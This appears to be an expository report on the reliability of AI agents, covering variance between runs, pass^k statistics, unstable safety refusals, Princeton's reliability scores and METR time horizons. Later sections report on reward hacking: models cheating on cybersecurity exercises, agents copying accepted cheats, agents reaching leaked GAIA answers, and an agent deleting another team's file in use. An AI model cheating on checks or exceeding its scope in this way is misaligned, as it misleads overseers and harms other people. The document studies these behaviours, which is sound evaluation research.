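An agent's surroundings also vary between runs. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) ran agents at temperature zero on 50 web projects, each a chain of 20 tasks. Sometimes a test server had not started when the agent first contacted it, a command timed out, or a directory listed its files in a different order, so even a model with perfectly repeatable arithmetic would have received different inputs.

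Their experiment compared agents with and without a tool that gives feedback after a failed first attempt. Because the tool does nothing until the first attempt fails, they treated every difference in first-attempt results as noise. These results changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) with one model and on 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another.

These figures probably overstate the noise. An agent that fails a task twice has to skip the rest of the project, so one early failure can change the results of many later tasks. Some of the differences are also effects of the tool, because when its feedback helps the agent solve an early task, the agent can reach later tasks it would otherwise have missed. But large swings also occurred with the tool switched off. On one such project, the agent solved 25% of the tasks at the first attempt in one run and none in the other.

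### Two ways to count success

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark's pass^8 is the average over its tasks, and it depends on how the failures are spread. Consider three agents that each have an average success rate of 90%. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, so its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. The third always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%.

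In practice p is unknown. Using the observed success rate in its place tends to overestimate pass^k, especially when runs are few. Researchers instead run each task m times, count the c successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%, whereas 0.8⁵ would give 33%. The matching formula for pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k).

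The m runs have to be separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in which evaluators count unit tests instead of runs. A single program that passed 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, although it failed the task.

Even a perfect pass^10 is weak evidence of high reliability. By the same calculation as the rule of three, an agent that succeeds in all ten runs of a task could still have a failure probability as high as 26% on that task, at 95% confidence. Ten runs can reveal inconsistency, but they are too few to show that an agent meets even the loosest safety integrity level.

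### How much results vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. They used two programs for running the agents and two temperature settings, and repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where one agent's ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

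Much of the variation between runs doesn't show up in a benchmark score, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, the agent would solve only 0.5% in all five attempts, so it must nearly always solve some tasks and solve many more only sometimes. The stronger Devstral-2 solved 63.5% on average, 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time.

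The gap was also wide for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested one based on GPT-5. It completed about 78% of tasks in at least one of ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten, so on roughly two tasks in five a user could have seen either a success or a failure. All these models have stronger successors, so the percentages don't describe current models.

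Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in much more depth. They gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. They scored each improved program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score, known as AUC, was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715.

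One study ran six pairings of an agent program with a model 52 times each. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. Someone who ran an agent three times would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no violation.

Among the remaining runs, the pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing (0.0107). In comparisons of two pairings on the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Scores may vary more or less on other tasks, and changes to the outside services that ran the models may account for part of the spread.

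### Refusals that change from run to run

Safety testers often send each harmful request to a model once and record whether the model refuses. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four small models 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that fix the sequence of random choices). A separate model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature zero alone, it changed for 5% to 12%.

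Some of this variation came from the labelling. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 81 requests changed label at temperature zero, but for at least nine of them the judge model had given different labels to five identical responses. Labels varied most for ambiguous requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text had unstable labels, compared with none of those about self-harm.

Larsen recommends several samples per request. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95% of the time and ten matched it 98% of the time. But the majority label is the wrong standard against an attacker, who can ask repeatedly and needs only one harmful answer. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 20 independent attempts. Among the requests that produced any full compliance in Larsen's data,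 the median expected number of attempts to get it was two. Pass^k, with a refusal counted as a success, is a better measure here. The four models tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Developers often want to know whether one agent is better than another, or whether an update has made an agent worse. The number of runs they need depends on the difference they want to detect (d) and the standard deviation between runs (s):

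runs of each system ≈ 16s²/d²

With that many runs, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d and a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

| Comparison | Difference (d) | Standard deviation (s) | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, score on 500 tasks | 5 points | 1.5 points | 2 |
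| Coding agents, score on 500 tasks | 2 points | 1.5 points | 9 |
| Coding agents, score on 500 tasks | 1 point | 1.5 points | 36 |
| Larger and smaller model, flight-delay task | 0.0091 AUC | 0.0104 AUC | 21 |
| Two agents on the same model, flight-delay task | 0.0039 AUC | 0.0104 AUC | 113 |

The first three rows come from Bjarnason and colleagues and the others from Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka. An agent attempts all 500 tasks in each run of the coding benchmark, so the 36 runs needed to detect a one-point difference amount to 18,000 attempts per agent. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a published improvement of two or three points may be noise if each system was run only once.

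Comparing rates of rare failures takes far more runs. For a pass-or-fail result, s² is close to the failure probability when failures are rare. Distinguishing an agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails twice in 1,000 therefore takes about 24,000 independent attempts by each. A developer who tests an update on a few hundred tasks could double the rate of rare failures without noticing.

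### Whether determinism would make agents more reliable

A deterministic agent is easier to repair because an engineer can replay a failure, find the step where it began and check that a fix works on the same case. When an agent's failures depend on chance, a rerun may succeed even if the fix did nothing.

The effect of determinism on success is less certain. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three open-weight models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, first with ordinary sampling and then at temperature zero with batch-invariant operations.

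| Model | Average success, sampling | Average success, deterministic | All three runs succeed, sampling | All three runs succeed, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 29.3% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 25.9% | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 29.0% | 15.2% | 20.5% |

Two models improved and one got worse. If nothing had varied between runs, the average success rate would have equaled the rate of success in all three runs. The two rates remained 8 to 13 points apart, so something other than token sampling still varied, probably the desktop environment.

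An agent may interpret an ambiguous instruction differently on each run. Clearer instructions helped all three of the larger models tested. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. These gains are not directly comparable with those from determinism, because the models were different. The researchers also used the marking script to help write the clarifications, and an ordinary user would not have that script.

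If an agent is deterministic, one run of a task is enough to learn whether it can do the task under those conditions, and operators can exclude the tasks it fails. However, determinism guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input, and even an extra greeting at the start of a message makes a new input. A deterministic agent can still give wrong answers, and a claim that it is highly reliable requires just as much testing, because testers still don't know which inputs cause failures.

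### Where variety is useful

Variety between attempts helps when something can check the results. A deterministic agent that gets stuck will get stuck in the same place again, but a random one may find another route. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, although Devstral-2 did about equally well at a low temperature and at zero.

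Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how much scores on the flight-delay task improved when they kept the best of several attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules. Three attempts raised the median score from 0.7412 to 0.7493, a gain of 0.0081, but on flights from the following year the gain was only 0.0022. The main benefit was protection against bad runs. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th-percentile score by 0.0240 and the 95th-percentile score by only 0.0076. Rejecting rule-breaking runs first was essential because they had the highest scores.

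Retrying also requires that a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer can discard code that fails its tests, so pass@k is a fair measure of a coding agent whose work is tested. An agent that sends payments cannot take back its first attempt, so pass^k is the relevant measure for its users.

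## Experiments that change the wording, the tools or the model version

In use, people phrase the same request in different ways and make typing errors, tools time out, and developers replace their models every few months. In one of the broadest tests of robustness to such changes, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University changed the wording, tools and data formats for 15 models and reported the results alongside measures of consistency, predictability and harm.

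### Four properties from safety engineering

The Princeton team looked for requirements that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car making, railways and process control, and settled on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency matters in a reactor protection system, which has to respond in the same way whenever conditions call for a shutdown. Aircraft makers test for robustness by exposing equipment to extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. The team based predictability on nuclear risk analysis, in which analysts list thousands of ways a plant can fail and estimate how likely each is. It uses "safety" narrowly, to mean that failures do limited harm, much as aviation reserves its strictest limits for the worst failures.

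The team offers its scores as something researchers can measure now, and does not claim that they measure reliability in the classical sense. That would require a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and stated operating conditions, and the team argues that general-purpose agents so far have none of these. Pan and colleagues adopt the same four properties and add two, recoverability and governability, for agents that keep memory or act on the outside world.

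### How the team tested the agents

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. All three companies have released stronger models since.

The team tested each agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

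The agents attempted every task five times without changes. The team then tested three kinds of change:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Formats.** The team renamed data fields and rewrote dates and times, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".
- **Faults.** Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refused connection.

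After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

### From runs to scores

On each task, outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has p̂ = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that succeeds in one of five also scores 0.36, because the formula measures how much the runs agree, whether they succeed or fail. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04. Using so few runs makes agents look slightly steadier than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.20, although its true consistency is zero.

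The preprint used a different formula, set out in Princeton's *Methodology*. It divided the variance between runs by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the ratio from 1. With five runs, the ratio is 1.25 for any mixture of successes and failures, so the score was −0.25, which the software raised to zero. Four successes in five therefore scored the same as three, and the average score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

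Four readers noticed the mistake. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website with the updated results, attributes it to how the software estimated the variance. Correcting only the estimate would have made the ratio exactly 1 and left the score at zero. The final formula works because it also divides by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail result can have.

To assess consistency, the team also measures whether successful runs use the same mix of actions in the same order, and whether cost, time and similar resources stay stable. Robustness is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 75% to 63% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.84.

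Predictability is 1 minus the average Brier penalty. An agent that was 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81 on that task, while one that was 60% confident and wrong loses 0.36. The overall score is a plain average:

overall score = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

The team reports safety separately from this average because combining it with the other scores would hide rare but severe harm. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent that did severe harm in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99.

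### Test answers within the agents' reach

While preparing the final version, the team found three ways for agents to get GAIA's answers. A file in a directory that the agents could read held the correct answer beside the question. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell that it was taking a well-known test. Many agents also went directly to websites that host copies of the answers. The team removed the answers and the name and blocked common websites that host the benchmark.

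An agent that looks up an answer will probably get it right on every run, so such leaks can raise consistency as well as accuracy. Other defects had the opposite effect, such as a missing software component that had made the agents fail every task involving an Excel file. The final version also added models and changed the consistency formula, so a difference from the preprint's scores cannot be attributed to any one of these corrections.

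### What the team found

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton's website.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on every run | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Stable use of resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
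| Robustness to format changes | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Weak agents can also be consistent because they keep failing. The least accurate agent, which solved 16.7% of its tasks, had a higher outcome consistency (0.80) than one that solved 71.1% (0.71).

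For most agents, rephrasing lowered accuracy more than faults or new formats did. The drop was larger on GAIA than on the customer-service tasks. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search, while the customer-service tasks allow fewer actions, so a misreading does less damage. Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases. GPT-4o was instructed to keep every detail, but the filter on its output removed only stray formatting and texts shorter than ten characters, so it would not have caught a paraphrase that dropped a condition.

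The high scores for tool faults are weaker evidence than they seem. In the team's published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. If the experiments followed this code, the agent saw an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105), and the other faults only caused short delays. An agent making ten calls per task would then see no errors in about four tasks out of five. The test did not include longer outages or redesigned databases, and the team considers its set of disruptions narrow.

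Recent models were better calibrated, but most could not identify their own failures. On τ-bench, nearly all were so overconfident that handing their least confident cases to a person would have worked no better than choosing cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, the models' ability to tell their failures from their successes did not improve noticeably between generations, and it got worse for some of the newest models.

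Newer models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The severity scores depend on the judging model and on the scale the team applied to its ratings. The judge's instructions rate an exposure of personal data as "high", at 6 to 8 out of 10, but the scoring formula counts anything up to 8 as medium at most.

### Whether reliability has barely improved

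The team concludes that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

The overall reliability scores run from 0.69 to 0.87. Across the 15 agents on the website, their correlation with accuracy is about 0.92, and ten more points of accuracy go with a score about 0.026 higher. The metrics are therefore less independent of capability than the team intended. Predictability accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in overall score between the six most accurate agents and the six least accurate. An agent that always reports full confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise that score by becoming more accurate,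 without getting better at estimating when it will be wrong.

The scale also makes progress look slow. Weak agents already score well on consistency if they fail every time, and on robustness if rephrasing doesn't make them worse, so their scores have little room to rise. The best agent is 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress need not be slow in absolute terms. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

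The scores also depend on the choice of weights. Leaving out predictability and weighting the other two properties equally gives an agent that solves 27.6% of its tasks about the same score as one that solves 71.1%. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, objected that the right weights depend on the use, since a bank cares more about harmful errors than about variable costs. The reviewer also doubted the agents' self-reported confidence and the use of one AI model to judge another's harm, and asked whether overlapping metrics count the same weakness twice. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes the preprint as theoretical work without validation at scale. That description is too harsh, because the study ran its benchmarks about 500 times, though on only 191 different tasks.

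Two equally accurate agents that sometimes fail can still differ in how predictable their failures are. Rabanser and colleagues make this point in response to a more basic objection, that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. They accept the objection for an agent that is always right, since it is necessarily consistent and can truthfully claim certainty. In their blog post, they estimate that random failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there.

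There is good evidence that capable agents still gave different results from run to run, lost accuracy when users rephrased a request, and often missed their own failures. The evidence on how fast these problems are shrinking is much weaker, because the answer depends on the scale and the weights.

### Why 0.87 is not a failure probability

The agent that scored 0.87 solved 74.6% of its tasks and failed about a quarter of them, so 0.87 is not its success rate, nor is 0.13 its failure rate per demand. The score averages a squared difference, a forecasting penalty and ratios of accuracies, so readers cannot calculate the number of failures from it. An agent that solved the same two GAIA questions on every run, failed the other 163 and correctly predicted each result would have perfect consistency and predictability while failing 99% of the time.

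The score is not equivalent to a safety integrity level (SIL) either, because a SIL concerns dangerous failures and the overall score does not measure harm. The share of tasks with a rule violation, which is 1% to 2% for the best agents, is a closer match. But a skipped identity check is not always dangerous, and the standard's limits for an agent this busy are per hour, not per task.

The number of tasks also limits what the results can show. Even if an agent passed all 191 tasks, with each counted once, the rule of three would only put its failure probability on similar tasks below about 1.6%. For the 26 customer-service tasks alone, the bound would be about 11%.

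### Instructions and surroundings that change conduct

The Princeton paraphrases were meant to leave the task the same. Other researchers changed the meaning of the instructions to see whether a few sentences would stop agents from cheating, that is, satisfying an automatic check without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. An operator who writes "do not cheat" in the instructions is relying on the agent to follow them every time.

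In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises. Under the ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. The models honestly solved only 26.1% of the exercises. The harshest of three prompts listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%.

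Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under that prompt, and the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under the stricter wording. The study ran each combination of model, exercise and prompt only once, giving 1,518 records, so chance could explain some of these increases, but the overall fall is too large to be chance. *quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms* also found cheating highly sensitive to wording, in a small test of OpenAI and Anthropic models with four scenarios.

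Other agents' behavior can have a stronger effect than instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

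When Vaid changed only the label, marking the cheat as rejected, most agents still copied it. The effect of seeing a cheat also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Tests of an agent working alone would miss this, so an operating envelope for a team of agents has to cover what they can read from one another.

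### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The differences between models are just as large. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

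*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios covering 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

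| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom results is far too wide to be due to chance. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

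The rates apply to these scenarios and are not estimates of how often the models cheat in daily work. They are also hard to compare with rates from other cheating benchmarks, because definitions and detection methods differ. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another AI model to find such cases and treats its figures as lower bounds, because that model may miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on an AI judge by planting loopholes in its tasks and using a program to detect when an agent exploits them. Detection is dependable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

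### What changes with a new model or agent program

A new model version can behave quite differently from the previous one, even if their names are almost the same. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. This improvement makes an operator's records of the older model's behavior out of date. A good result on one test also does not guarantee a good result on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models, which cheated more than OpenAI's, were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

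Even an apparent improvement in a model can disrupt the procedures built around it. On GAIA, the Princeton team found Claude Opus 4.5 well calibrated, while its successor Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. Suppose a company lets an agent act alone whenever it reports at least 80% confidence and sends everything else to a person. Switching to the newer model would give the company more cases to review, even though the agent had become more accurate. If the newer model had been overconfident instead, more wrong results would have escaped review.

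Comparing model versions fairly requires keeping everything else the same. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the same agent program, five extra times each, and applied four of the Princeton metrics. The agent program has to stay fixed because it also affects how agents fail. In the same study, agents in one program tended to report the wrong metric, while agents in another more often ran out of time or failed to install the software they needed. The Princeton team used only one program for each benchmark, so its scores describe combinations of a model and a program. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) recommends treating the whole configuration as the thing under test.

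A provider can also alter a model without changing its name, and comparisons between named releases cannot detect this. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests at regular intervals. An operator would need to keep a fixed set of tasks and repeat it often enough to notice a change. Having an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85% requires about 700 independent runs before the change and another 700 after it, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two agents.

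## Experiments on longer tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail. If a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 99%, the chance that it gets them all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete 95% of 100-step tasks, the agent needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/100) per step, or about 99.95%. That is one error in roughly 2,000 steps instead of one in 100.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step is necessary and that the agent never repairs a mistake. As with pass^k, the success rate is higher when errors cluster in certain tasks. An agent that makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half completes 57% of its tasks, compared with 37% if the same errors were spread evenly.

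Repairing mistakes can make a bigger difference. A coding agent that sees an error message and corrects its program has lost only some time. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of its mistakes, it completes 90% of 100-step tasks. If it fixes 95% of them, it completes 95%, the same as if it made one-twentieth as many mistakes and fixed none. This only works if the agent notices the mistake and can still undo it. Most agents in the Princeton tests were poor at telling their failures from their successes, so they probably leave many mistakes unrepaired.

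### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A count of steps is a poor measure because agents divide work into steps in different ways. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

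METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. Each agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

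P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

Here P is the probability of success, t is the human time, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 80%.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In six runs of each task that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

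### The figures for 2026

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's May 2026 summary, in which the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. METR thought that the companies' unreleased models had probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

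Newer models are too capable for the test to measure well, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. The model still occasionally misread detailed instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Such mistakes are harder to fix than a crash because they produce no error message. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

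The human timings add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate was much more robust, with the estimated doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation.

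Some of the successes are also doubtful. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data on research work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations rely on general benchmark scores, not METR's own measurements, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

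### Whether agents have a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its success rate then decays exponentially, as a radioactive substance does, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

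P(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for any success rate p is T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/690. If horizons doubled every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

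Agents would fail at a constant rate if tasks had many necessary steps and mistakes were never repaired, as the 0.99¹⁰⁰ calculation assumes. Ord therefore took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was close to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal test.

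People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, about half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% still succeeded at 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. A constant failure rate would halve it every hour and a half, which gives 0.4%, so the gap is far larger than Ord stated. The gap may exist because people are better at repairing mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the data combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant failure rate.

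Later results fit the half-life model less well. Across more recent models, Metavert puts the 80% horizon at between a quarter and a tenth of the 50% horizon. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

P(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less often throughout a task, but k barely changed.

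A falling failure rate does not show that agents repair their mistakes, because the rate can seem to fall even if it is constant within each task, as Ord noted in 2025. This happens when some tasks are riskier per minute than others, so that most of the successes at long durations come from the safer ones. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that tasks do differ this much. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. To measure repair directly, researchers would have to trace individual mistakes and record what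 the agent did next.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Most engineering uses need success rates far above 80%, and at those rates the prediction depends on the choice of curve. The table shows what three curves predict for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The logistic and Weibull curves also match the agent's 80% horizon of an hour and a half, but the curve that assumes a constant failure rate cannot.

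| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Logistic (METR's) | 1.5 hours | 44 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Weibull | 1.5 hours | 18 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

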